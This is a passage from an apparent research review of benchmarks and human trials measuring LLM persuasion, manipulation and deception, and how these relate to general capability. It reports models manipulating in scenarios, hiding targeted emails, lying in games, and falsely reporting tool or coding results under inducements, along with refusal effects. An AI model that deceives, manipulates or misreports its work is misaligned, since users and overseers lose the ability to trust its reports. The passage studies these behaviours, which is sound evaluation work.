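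The same multiplication gives a rough estimate of how much a general factor could explain. The products average about 0.13 over all 28 pairs, compared with the 0.25 the researchers found. Among the five rational tests, they average 0.42, compared with an actual 0.56. So capability explains most of the agreement among the rational tests, but apparently not all of it. The rest could come from a shared skill at persuasion, or from general capability that the two benchmarks didn't measure.

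### Rational persuasion and manipulation

Scores on the five rational tests correlated moderately with one another (average rank correlation 0.56). Scores on the three reliable manipulation tests were nearly uncorrelated with one another (0.03) and with the rational tests (0.06). Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five rational tests and among the bottom two on all three manipulation tests.

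If this split is real, persuasion is at least two things, and only one of them behaves like a technical skill. But the evidence is thin. The 0.03 is an average of only three numbers, one for each pair of the three tests. Dementaviciute and colleagues also tried eighteen ways of grouping the tests, such as by topic, by length of conversation and by who produces the score, so some grouping was likely to look good by chance. The split between rational persuasion and manipulation had a *p*-value of 0.036 before correction for all eighteen and 0.39 after.

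With only eight tests, the result could hardly have been much clearer. There are 56 ways to divide them into a group of five and a group of three, so even a perfect split would have a *p*-value of about 0.018 before any correction. The researchers call the pattern indicative.

It also depends on how Benign Request is classified. They counted the test as rational persuasion because the request is harmless, but the prompt lists fifteen manipulative strategies that the model may use.

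On average, agreement was 0.40 higher between tests of the same kind than between tests of different kinds. This gap shrank to 0.13 after the researchers removed the effect of capability, and to 0.16 after they excluded attempts that models refused or left empty. Much of the apparent difference between the two kinds of persuasion may therefore come from capability and refusals.

### How refusals distort the scores

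Researchers have no agreed way to score a model that refuses to persuade. Of the seven academic studies whose tests Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted, five do not mention refusals. In their main results, Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refused attempt as zero, the same as an attempt that convinced nobody. This describes how the released model behaves, but it mixes ability with willingness. When they recalculated everything without the refused and empty attempts, the average agreement rose from 0.25 to 0.34.

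A few results caused most of this. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and leaving out that result accounted for more than half of the rise. It also refused nearly every round of MakeMePay, as did GPT-OSS 120B. Both models' near-minimum scores mostly reflect refusals rather than failed attempts to persuade.

Models can also decline without saying so. In False Claim, a model receives a question and a false answer and must write misleading evidence for that answer. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. A program that searches for refusal phrases misses these cases, so they are counted as failed persuasion. Counting both kinds of refusal, the share of paragraphs in which models declined ranged from 12% for EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG, to 84% for Claude Fable 5.1.

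More capable models declined a larger share of paragraphs (rank correlation 0.76), and models that declined a larger share scored lower (correlation −0.81). These two correlations explain how a test of persuasion could have a correlation of −0.57 with capability.

The researchers then scored only the paragraphs that argued for the false claim. This changed the ranking, and the strongest models were now among the best at misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol convinced the persuadee 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. False Claim's average correlation with the other seven tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38.

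The 91% may be too high, because GPT-5.6 Sol chose which false claims to support. If it supported the more plausible ones and corrected the absurd ones, it had easier claims to argue for than a model that supported them all. GPT-4.1 mini was both the persuadee and the judge of whether a paragraph supported its claim, so it may have been more likely to count a paragraph as support when it found the paragraph convincing. Neither problem seems large enough to turn a correlation of −0.57 into a positive one, but the size of the reversal is uncertain.

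False Claim scores mostly measure how often each model refuses. If researchers added them to a table of technical benchmarks, the test would load negatively on the general factor, and they might mistake this for evidence that deceptive persuasion is a separate skill, or even one that declines as models improve.

The written tests had the same problem on a smaller scale, when models preferred polite answers to effective ones. Developers can get around it by testing a model before its final safety training, which outsiders usually cannot do. OpenAI, which created MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, runs them on models before and after adding its safety measures.

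### Willingness by itself

Some researchers set out to measure how often models manipulate, rather than how well. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, put six models through 13,590 scenarios in six environments:

- In Bargaining, a model can overstate how much it values something in order to get a larger share.
- In Debate, it argues for a false claim before three jurors.
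- In Village Commons, it can keep its tokens and live off what others contribute to a shared pool.
- In Sales, it answers a buyer's questions about a product that may be defective.
- In Committee, it has a secret tie to one of the candidates it is rating.
- In Inbox Triage, it sorts someone's email under a hidden instruction to hide certain topics.

Zaman and colleagues ranked the models by how much they manipulated in each of the first five environments, using the scenarios in which the instructions permitted manipulation. The average rank correlation between environments was 0.055, and four of the ten pairs had negative correlations. The model that manipulated most in Debate manipulated least in Sales. They conclude that models have no stable tendency to manipulate.

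With six models, a single rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.45, so the individual figures mean little. The average is more informative, though all ten pairs use the same six models. The measures are also different enough that low agreement between them isn't surprising. Debate counts how often the jurors' beliefs shift by at least 10 points, which depends on skill, while Sales counts misleading and false answers whether or not the buyer believes them.

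The evidence on what made individual models manipulate is more useful here. In Bargaining, Zaman and colleagues sometimes set the penalty for lying so high that a lie always lost more than it gained. The five models that reason before answering then almost stopped lying. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, lied about as often as before, and they think it was not weighing the penalty against the gain.

Llama also hid the most email. When the instructions allowed it, Llama misdirected messages on the targeted topic at a rate 72 percentage points higher than other messages. Even when the instructions forbade it, the difference was about 20 points. For Claude Opus 4.7, the difference was zero in nearly every condition.

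A technically weaker model can manipulate more than a stronger one, because it misjudges the incentives or follows prohibitions badly. Crude manipulation, such as hiding an email, takes hardly any skill, so a developer worried about this kind of harm cannot take reassurance from poor results on technical tests.

The research organisation FAR.AI measures willingness more directly with its Attempt-to-Persuade Eval. The eval prompts a model to persuade someone of a harmful view and records whether the model tries, regardless of whether it would succeed. The clearly harmful topics include terrorist recruitment and human trafficking.

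Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, ran this test on three leading models from the previous six months. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever tried to persuade on extreme topics. Gemini 3 Pro almost always did, whereas its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, tried only 35% of the time. The rate rose and fell over a year of Gemini Pro releases, with no overall trend.

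Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade about 90% of the time when it reasoned briefly before answering, and about 25% of the time when it reasoned at length. The amount of reasoning made no difference for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. When Kowal and colleagues removed two sentences from the prompt, including one that told the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, Gemini 3 Pro still tried 75% of the time.

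None of these models is technically weak, so general capability can hardly explain their differences in willingness. Kowal and colleagues attribute low rates to concerted effort in post-training and evaluation.

### Simulated people and real ones

The tests with a persuadee rely on the assumption that convincing GPT-4.1 mini is much like convincing a person. As a partial check, Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced the persuadee with a Claude model in two tests, using 20 items from each, and the new rankings correlated 0.77 and 0.83 with the old ones. A different judge gave almost the same rankings on Rationale and MakeMeSay (correlations of 0.97 or more) and a somewhat different one on Benign Request (0.73). On Rationale, the only judged test with published human verdicts, GPT-4o agreed with people 77% of the time.

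Reduce Meat has two simulated people, one easy to persuade and one hard, and the models that did best with one tended to do slightly worse with the other (a rank correlation of −0.30). Human judgments are also an imperfect standard. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) asked crowdworkers which of two speakers was more persuasive. Their agreement was only 0.188, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the overall ranking of the 22 speakers stayed stable.

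Shanghai AI Lab (*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, 2025) ran the same persuasion task on people and on OpenAI's o4-mini, which simulated a person. Nearly 9,000 people used a 1-to-10 scale to rate their support for ideas such as banning disposable plastic, then talked with a model that tried to move them towards the opposite view. On average, persuasion succeeded 51% of the time with people and 76% of the time with o4-mini.

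The simulated persuadee gives in too easily, and it also ranks the models differently from people, which matters more. Across the nine models with published results for both simulated and human persuadees, the two sets of success rates have a rank correlation of only about 0.5. GPT-4o had the second-highest success rate with the simulated persuadee and the second-lowest with people.

The laboratory reports that the risk of persuasion rises clearly with general capability. Its published figures support this better when the models are persuading people than when they are persuading o4-mini. The table gives the rank correlation, calculated from those figures, between the models' success rates and their MMLU-Pro scores. In the third version, the models tried to change o4-mini's vote on public policy questions.

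| Who the model had to persuade | Models or settings | Rank correlation with MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9 | 0.8 |
| o4-mini, on the same topics | 10 | 0.1 |
| o4-mini, on policy votes | 21 | 0.3 |

The correlation of 0.8 suggests that automated tests may understate how closely persuasion follows capability, perhaps because o4-mini is persuaded by things that don't persuade people. But the samples are too small to be sure. The 95% confidence interval around 0.8, based on nine models, runs from about 0.3 to 0.96, and the one around 0.1, based on ten, runs from about −0.55 to 0.7. The correlation of 0.1 also rises to about 0.4 if we use the average change in o4-mini's rating instead of the success rate.

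Shanghai AI Lab also warns that a model's size does not reliably predict how well it persuades. In the vote test, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 66% for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. In the older Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 57% at 7 billion parameters to 70% at 32 billion, then fell to 59% at 72 billion. General ability can't explain these results, although refusals or other effects of safety training might. The lab notes that safeguards added by commercial providers may have influenced the results.

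Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated both simulated tests on ten newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the next version of the Shanghai report. In the vote test, GPT-5.2 had the lowest success rate, at 65%, while Seed-OSS, an open ByteDance model with 36 billion parameters, reached 92%. They conclude that success at persuading simulated voters does not rise in a straight line with general capability. They don't report how often each model refused or held back, so GPT-5.2's low rate could reflect either lower ability or less willingness to persuade.

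The rankings from their two tests also differed from each other. Doubao-Seed-1.8, another ByteDance model, had the highest success rate of the ten in the vote test and the lowest when the task was to reverse an opinion. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between the two tests was about 0.1. Success rates in the second test were all between 82% and 99%, so small differences determined the order.

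## Games and scenarios that test deception

Deception researchers mostly measure how well a model can deceive separately from how often it does, whereas automated persuasion tests often mix how well a model can manipulate with how often it agrees to. Deception skill is how well a model creates false beliefs when its role requires it. Researchers usually measure it in games such as Mafia, in which some players must hide which side they are on. Deception rate is how often a model misleads others when it could have been honest, which researchers measure by putting it in many such situations and counting.

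How often a model lies can differ from how well it lies. Suppose one model lies in 5% of its conversations and people always believe it, while another lies in 60% and people always notice. The second model lies more often but is worse at it. An argument that a model is unable to deceive people therefore needs evidence of low skill, and a low rate of lying is not enough.

### From wins to ratings

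In a game, the rules decide who wins, so researchers don't need a judge. But a simple count of wins is unfair if some models faced stronger opponents. Elo ratings correct for this, and tournaments between language models often use a close relative, the Bradley–Terry model. If A's rating is *D* points above B's, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D* / 400))

Suppose model A beats model B in 30 of 40 games. The odds are 3 to 1, so the gap between their ratings is 400 × log₁₀(3) = 191 points. If their average rating is set at 1000, A has 1095 and B has 905. A third model, C, beats B in 24 of 40 games. Those odds are 1.5 to 1, so C is 70 points above B. The ratings predict that A would beat C at odds of 3 / 1.5 = 2 to 1, or 67% of the time, even though A and C have not played each other.

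Adding C also raises A's rating from 1095 to 1104, even though A hasn't played another game, because the average of all three must still be 1000. The rating is relative to these opponents, and it assumes that one kind of strength decides every game.

### Skill across many games

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had ten models play 22 games against one another, 18 of them competitive. The models ranged from Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The games included repeated matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, economic games such as bargaining, bluffing games such as Liar's Dice, and six hidden-role games such as Werewolf, a version of Mafia.

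A rating based on the ten games that involve deception put 43 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order as the rating based on all 18. Some agreement was inevitable because the ten games make up more than half of the 18, so this is limited evidence that deception follows general skill at games. Comparisons with outside benchmarks are more informative, and their results depend heavily on the type of game. The table gives rank correlations across the ten models. ToMBench is a multiple-choice test of theory of mind.

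| Rating based on | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-role games | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Matrix games | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Economic games | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The first row is the best evidence so far for the colleague's argument. Players in hidden-role games must lie, or spot lies, over a whole conversation, and the models that did well on science questions mostly won. But with only ten models, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.81 runs from about 0.37 to 0.95. The models also vary widely in ability, which raises the correlation, and none of them is a leading model of 2026.

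The models ranked differently in the bluffing games, where Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters came third and the 27-billion version came last. Across the ten models, the published ratings for bluffing and hidden-role games have a rank correlation of only about 0.37. Both kinds of game reward deception, but players in Liar's Dice deceive by making false bids about hidden dice, while players in Werewolf tell stories that others can question.

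Negotiation hardly separated the models. GPT-5-mini was ahead, and the other nine were within 27 points of one another, so the best of those nine would beat the worst about 54% of the time. Scores this close can't show whether negotiation is a separate skill. These games may be poor at measuring it.

He and colleagues also rated each model separately on the two sides of every hidden-role game. In Resistance, hidden Spies try to sabotage missions while the other players try to keep them off the teams.

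| | Rating when looking for Spies | Rating as a Spy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 1296 | 1076 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 603 | 1050 |

The 693-point gap in the first column implies that GPT-5-mini would do better about 98% of the time, while the 26-point gap in the second implies about 54%. A developer who knew only the small model's low detection score would greatly underestimate its ability to deceive. This comparison covers one game and two models, but He and colleagues also found large gaps between detecting and deceiving elsewhere, and the stronger skill varied by model.

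Part of deceiving someone is not giving the truth away. He and colleagues measured this in two games by counting how often a model avoided revealing its side's secret word or location. These rates had rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.91 with FANToM, another theory-of-mind test, but only 0.34 to 0.51 with MMLU-Pro and GPQA. This may mean that keeping secrets depends more on tracking what other people know than on general knowledge, but ten models are too few to establish it.

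A model's default play may also be far from its best. After ten practice games of Werewolf against itself, GPT-5-mini wrote a strategy guide. With the guide in its prompt, it won 67% of its games as a Werewolf against an unaided copy of itself, up from 37%. With a guide it wrote from the rules alone, it won 18%. Practice helped little in the two other games He and colleagues tried. An inability argument based on the 37% would have underestimated what the model could do after ten practice games.

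### Separate scores in Mafia

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) simplifies Mafia enough for a formula to describe it. The four players are a mafioso, a detective who knows who the mafioso is, and two villagers. The mafioso removes one villager before the conversation starts. The remaining three players talk for two rounds and vote to arrest someone. The detective and the mafioso usually accuse each other, so the result depends on whom the villager believes.

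The formula gives the chance *p* that the mafioso escapes:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *v* × (*m* − *d*)

Here *m* is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at disclosing the truth, and *v* is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. When *m* is 1 less than *d*, the mafioso escapes 27% of the time if *v* is 1 and 12% of the time if *v* is 2. If *v* is 0, the villager guesses at random.

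Costa and Vicente ran 14,000 games with ten models. They fitted the formula, which uses three numbers per model, to four fifths of the combinations of models and predicted the rest. Its error was 77% smaller than that of always predicting 50%, so the three numbers describe this game well.

The models rank differently on the three numbers. Grok 3 Mini was the best detector, with 85.7% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 was the worst, with 50.6%, which is no better than guessing. But Claude Sonnet 4 was among the best deceivers. The rank correlation between deceiving and detecting, calculated from each model's total wins in the published tables, is 0.49. Without Claude Sonnet 4 it rises to about 0.80, so among the other models, better deceivers tended to be better detectors.

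Costa and Vicente didn't compare the scores with general benchmarks. The three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, were among the four weakest deceivers, and DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were the strongest, so the deception ranking roughly follows model size. The detection ranking follows size less closely, because all three small models beat Claude Sonnet 4 at detection.

These rankings also depend on the instructions. The usual prompt explains the game in about 800 words. When Costa and Vicente replaced it with a single sentence, the new deception scores correlated with the old ones at only 0.5, give or take 0.2, even though the models and rules were the same. A correlation between deception skill and any outside benchmark would be hard to interpret when the scores change this much with the prompt.

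### Among Us and human players

Among Us is a video game in which impostors try to kill the other players without being caught. Satvik Golechha and Adrià Garriga-Alonso built a text version in 2025 to rate models on deceiving and detecting. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, summarise this research as showing that reasoning models often excel at deceiving but are worse at detecting. In the game Resistance, GPT-5-mini was better at detecting than deceiving. Which skill is stronger probably depends on the game.

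Milkowski and Weninger's study shows why winning is a rough measure of deception. They ran 1,100 games of Among Us in which Llama 3.2 played every character, so the study can't rank models. Impostors usually won, and they won more often when there were more of them. Their deceptive messages were mostly vague, with few outright falsehoods. Impostors deceived more when other players suspected them, but deceiving more was not reliably linked to winning. When impostors have a large advantage under the rules, a high win rate can reflect that advantage rather than skill at deception.

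Hardly any of this research compares models with people. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) did so indirectly in *Hidden in Plain Text*. They took transcripts of 35 Mafia games played by copies of GPT-4o and 28 played by people, removed the parts that revealed players' roles, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to name the two mafia members. It correctly named at least one in 52% of attempts on the GPT-4o transcripts and 59% on the human ones. Kao and colleagues conclude that models deceive better than people.

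The evidence for that is weak. The human games had slightly fewer players, so random guessing would do better on them (40% against 38%). Adjusting for this reduces the difference from about six percentage points to about four. Even if every attempt were independent, a six-point gap would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The attempts aren't independent, because the researchers used each game several times, stopping on a different day each time.

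GPT-4o also wrote much longer messages than the people did, about 110 words compared with 6, and GPT-4 Turbo had nearly 70 times as much text to read per game when the players were models. It may have been better or worse at judging a style so like its own. Because the detector was a language model, the study can't show whether people would have been fooled. It also tested only one model as a player, so it can't show whether skill at deception correlates with general benchmark scores.

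### How often models deceive

Studies that measure how often models deceive use situations closer to ordinary work. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,532 tasks in three families. The model either uses tools and reports the results, writes code that must pass tests, or carries out a long process in which new facts may contradict its earlier reports. Each task has a neutral version and a version with an inducement to deceive, such as a reward for success or a lack of checking. The model always has the relevant facts, so a false report is unlikely to be an honest mistake. For example, it might claim to have downloaded a file after a tool error showed that the file didn't exist.

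Every one of the nine models deceived more often when there was an inducement. The table gives five of them.

| Deception rate with an inducement | Tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 81% | 22% | 99% |
| Grok 4.5 | 55% | 40% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 32% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36% | 68% | 79% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 27% | 11% | 94% |

Across all nine models, the rank correlation is about −0.1 between tool use and coding, −0.3 between coding and long tasks, and 0.7 between tool use and long tasks. There is little sign of a general tendency to deceive, though nine models is a small sample. Zaman and colleagues found the same for manipulation. A model's neutral rate also does not predict its rate under an inducement well. On the long tasks, Grok 4.5 went from 3% in the neutral condition to almost 100% under an inducement, and the rank correlation between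 the two rates is about −0.1.

Xu and colleagues then compared the deception rates with each model's score on a similar capability benchmark. More capable models generally deceived less in tool use but tended to deceive slightly more in coding. On the long tasks, most rates were too close to 100% to show any pattern. A developer therefore couldn't infer a model's deception rate from its capability, or the reverse, without knowing the kind of task.

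Refusals also affect deception rates. Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 one inducement to deceive, then added others one at a time. With one, it deceived in 58.7% of tool-use tasks and refused 24.2% of them. With four, it deceived in 19.3% and refused 57.0%, perhaps because the setup had begun to look suspicious. Too many inducements can therefore make a model look more honest than it is.

Rates can vary even more in a single scenario. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four models play a game in which each chooses one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth most to a model that is alone in the room, and the fourth is a "death room", where a model loses a point. One model knows which room is the death room and is not told to hide or share this. Casey and colleagues tested eight models in that role, 49 times each.

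GPT-5.6 Terra deceived the other players in 6% of its games, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in every game. The rates ranged from 6% to 90% across the three GPT-5.6 models and from 59% to 100% across the three Claude models. The more capable models did not deceive less in either family. A weak technical score therefore would not suggest a low rate of deception, although eight models from four developers are too few to establish a general relationship.

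Small changes in the scenario can change the rates a lot. When Casey and colleagues told all four players that one of them knew which room was deadly, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 90% to 0% and Claude Opus 5's fell from 100% to 18%. The rates for Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 stayed high. Telling the informed model that the death room was permanently fatal substantially changed only Claude Opus 5's rate, which fell from 100% to 76%.

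Casey and colleagues also changed the deception rate of one open model, Qwen3.6 with 27 billion parameters, which originally deceived in 86% of its games. Adjusting its activations in a direction associated with honesty reduced the rate to 0%, and further training for honesty reduced it to 6%. They found no sign that either change made the model worse at playing, though they didn't run general benchmarks. If this holds for other models, developers can change how often a model deceives without much effect on its general capability.

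### What counts as deception

Casey and colleagues use a broad definition of deception that includes leaving others uninformed. In 69% of its games, Grok 4.6 stayed silent or went along with a plan that put another player in the death room. Without those games, its deception rate drops from 100% to 31%. Claude Opus 5 would keep a high rate under the narrower definition, because it suggested the death room to another player in 90% of its games. A model made a direct false statement about a room or its own knowledge in only one of the 392 games.

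The MASK benchmark (Richard Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition, counting a model's statement as a lie only when it contradicts the model's own belief. Its roughly 1,500 test cases put the model under pressure to say something false. The definition separates accuracy, which is whether the model's beliefs match the facts, from honesty, which is whether its statements match its beliefs. A model can therefore become more accurate without becoming more honest. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger models were not necessarily more honest on MASK. That fits the results from Casey and colleagues and suggests that honesty doesn't simply rise with the general factor.

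In a third approach, Agarwal and colleagues had models play Werewolf and label each of their own statements as honest or deceptive. Villagers, whose role requires no deception, labelled 71% of their statements deceptive, and Werewolves labelled 76% of theirs. The models either use the word "deceptive" very loosely or can't assess themselves, and in both cases the labels are a poor measure of how often they lie. The paper also reports the number of statements inconsistently, as 7,320 in its summary and 324 in its results section.

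### The limits of game results

The opponents in all these games were language models. In Mini-Mafia, DeepSeek V3.1 escaped in 58 of 100 games when GPT-4.1 Mini played both the detective and the villager, and in 20 of 100 when Grok 3 Mini did. Its skill at deceiving can't have changed that much between opponents, so the escape rate also depends on who the opponents are. Results against people would differ again, as they did in the persuasion tests.

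Besides social skill, winning also requires players to follow the rules, remember earlier rounds and estimate probabilities, all of which probably depend on general capability. He and colleagues required each move in a fixed format and treated any unreadable reply as no move, so a small model could lose because of a formatting error. These demands may explain some of the 0.81 correlation between hidden-role ratings and MMLU-Pro, and the correlation could be lower for deception alone.

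In Sheriff of Nottingham, one player inspects the others' bags for contraband and may accept bribes to let them through. The smallest model, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, came last overall but first in this game. It inspected 84% of the bags that came with a bribe, and 85% of such bags contained contraband. GPT-5-mini often took the bribe, which earned it some gold but earned the smuggler more. The rules reward the simple habit of inspecting bags that come with a bribe, so the small model may have done well without any insight into the other players.

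The most serious problem with using these ratings in an inability argument is that they are relative. If every model in a tournament improved equally at deceiving and at detecting deception, all the ratings could stay the same while the risk to people might have grown. A rating of 1050 therefore can't show that a model is harmless. He and colleagues included a player that moves at random as a fixed point of comparison, but beating a random player is far easier than deceiving a person.

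## Persuasion trials with people and the effect of training

The opponents in the deception games were all language models, and simulated persuadees give in more easily than people do. Researchers have also run persuasion trials with people, some large enough to compare many models. In a typical trial, a model argues for one side of a political issue, and participants then rate their agreement with that side from 0 to 100. A control group rates its agreement without seeing the model's argument. Because researchers assign people to groups at random, the difference in average agreement measures the model's persuasive effect, in percentage points.

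These effects are small compared with the differences between people. If agreement has a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between two groups of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about ±2.2 points. That is small enough to detect a 10-point effect, but not a 2-point gap between two models. Researchers can narrow the margin by asking people's opinions beforehand and adjusting for them.

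### Single messages and model size

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the University of Oxford, led three of the main trials. The first, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), tested 24 models on 25,982 American adults. The models wrote messages of about 150 to 250 words on ten policy issues. Each participant read one of these messages, one written by the researchers, or nothing. The researchers had given all the open models the same training in following instructions so that they would differ mainly in size.

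They fitted this formula:

effect ≈ 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(parameters / 37.9 billion)

A model of average size in the sample, 37.9 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.77 points (95% confidence interval 4.07 to 7.48). The effect rose by 1.26 points (0.65 to 1.87) for each one-unit increase in the natural log of parameter count, so a tenfold increase in size adds about 2.9 points (1.5 to 4.3). This slope varied by issue, with a standard deviation of 0.87.

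Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as sharply diminishing returns, because going from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters adds no more persuasiveness than going from 7 billion to 70 billion. But this logarithmic pattern does not set persuasion apart from mathematics or coding. In the scaling study by Ruan and colleagues, the main component of benchmark scores also rose linearly with the logarithm of compute.

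The results for individual models are better evidence that persuasion levels off as models grow. The formula predicts an effect of 3.6 points for a model with 7 billion parameters and 8.4 points for one with 300 billion, the size the researchers assumed for GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Yet neither was significantly more persuasive than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5. No model was significantly more persuasive than the messages people wrote.

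To find out why larger models did better at all, the researchers scored the messages on length, variety of vocabulary, readability, moral and emotional language, and task completion. A message completed the task if it was legible, stayed on the issue and argued for the assigned side. Only task completion reliably predicted persuasion. Models that scored 2 or less out of 3 on it were not persuasive, and larger models scored higher. Once the researchers adjusted for task completion, the effect of size shrank towards zero and was no longer significant.

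The leading models of 2024 already had perfect scores for task completion. If larger models are more persuasive only because they are better at completing the task, further growth would add almost nothing to the persuasiveness of a single message. General ability would then matter up to a fairly low threshold and hardly at all above it. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the researchers did not preregister the analysis (publish the plan in advance) and could not randomly assign model size or task completion.

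### Conversations with 19 models

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the second trial, which had 76,977 British participants, most of whom discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Talking to GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. About 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained a month later.

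The researchers estimated the effect of size from the 17 models that had no special training in persuasion. They measured size by compute, which ranged from about 7 × 10²¹ operations for the smallest Qwen1.5 to an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3. The researchers trained some of the open models for conversation themselves, using the same 100,000 example dialogues for each. The companies that made the other models had trained them for conversation using their own methods.

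| Models | Gain in persuasion per tenfold compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Identical conversation training | 1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Trained by their developers | 0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The middle row gives the cleanest estimate because the models differ in size but not in post-training. It shows that persuasion rises modestly with scale. The last row is compatible with no gain from size and, just barely, with the same gain as in the middle row. The developers' models cover a narrower range of compute, so their slope is harder to estimate. Many of their compute figures are also estimates by outsiders, and the one for GPT-4.5 relies on remarks by industry insiders.

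Differences in post-training can affect persuasion more than differences in size. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.62 points, and the March 2025 version moved it by 11.76. The gap was 3.50 points in a direct comparison, even though the researchers assume that both versions had the same compute. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, gaining as much from size would take about 160 times the compute (3.50 / 1.59 = 2.2 tenfold steps). The slope is uncertain, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 44 to 1,900 times. The newer GPT-4o also moved opinion more than GPT-4.5 (10.51 points) and Grok 3 (9.05 points), both of which are probably much larger.

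Size and general ability are different things, so these results don't establish that persuasion is separate from general ability. Parameter count explained only about half of the dominant factor in Kearns's data. The two versions of GPT-4o differ in post-training that OpenAI has not disclosed, and that training may also have made the newer version better at mathematics and coding. The trial shows that compute is a poor predictor of how persuasive a leading model is. It doesn't compare its results with general benchmark scores, so it leaves open whether a technical test would predict persuasiveness better.

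### Leading models of late 2025

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested newer models on 19,145 participants in August and November 2025. The chatbots argued about raising the American minimum wage or letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The study measured the share of participants who ended up on the chatbot's side, so its results are not comparable with those from Hackenburg's trials.

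In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect (18.7 points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). These averages have standard errors of 2.9 to 5.1 points, but much of that uncertainty comes from differences between issues and between the two sides of each issue, which affect every model and so matter less for the ranking. On the minimum wage alone, the standard errors are 1.4 points and the order is the same. The gap between Claude and Grok there is 6 points, about three times its standard error.

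Refusals can't explain the differences, because the chatbots agreed to persuade in all but one of the conversations. The chatbots also ranked in the same order on both issues. This kind of persuasiveness therefore seems to be a fairly stable property of a model, even though the automated tests produced different rankings.

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their main evidence is that the new models beat campaign advertisements, whereas an earlier model only matched them. They did not test old and new models side by side, but Grok 4 was in both trials, which allows a rough comparison. The table shows the effects on opinion about the minimum wage.

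| Developer | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15.9 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 16.7 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Google | 14.1 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 13.6 (Gemini 3) |
| OpenAI | 11.7 (GPT-4.1) | 14.5 (GPT-5) |
| xAI | 12.7 (Grok 4) | 10.7 (Grok 4) |

The other three developers' newer models did better relative to Grok 4 than their older ones. OpenAI's went from 1.0 point behind to 3.8 points ahead, and Anthropic's lead grew from 3.2 points to 6.0. This fits the idea that persuasion improves along with everything else, but the evidence is thin because each change has a standard error of about 2.5 points and all of them depend on the same two results for Grok. Also, the models in the November trial argued both sides of each issue and only tried to persuade people who disagreed.

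xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam at its release in July 2025, about twice the 24.9% that OpenAI's o3 had scored a few months earlier. Yet in November it was the least persuasive of the four models, which a developer could not have predicted from the exam score. Because of range restriction, four models of similar ability provide little evidence about how exam scores and persuasiveness correlate.

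### Expert persuaders and the amount of information

The third of Hackenburg's trials, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, elite competitive debaters and professional fundraisers. The people tried to change opinions in text chats for cash prizes. The debaters chose the issues and had three weeks to prepare.

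| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion | AI's lead over them (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 tournament performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| 19 professional fundraisers | 6.9 points | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

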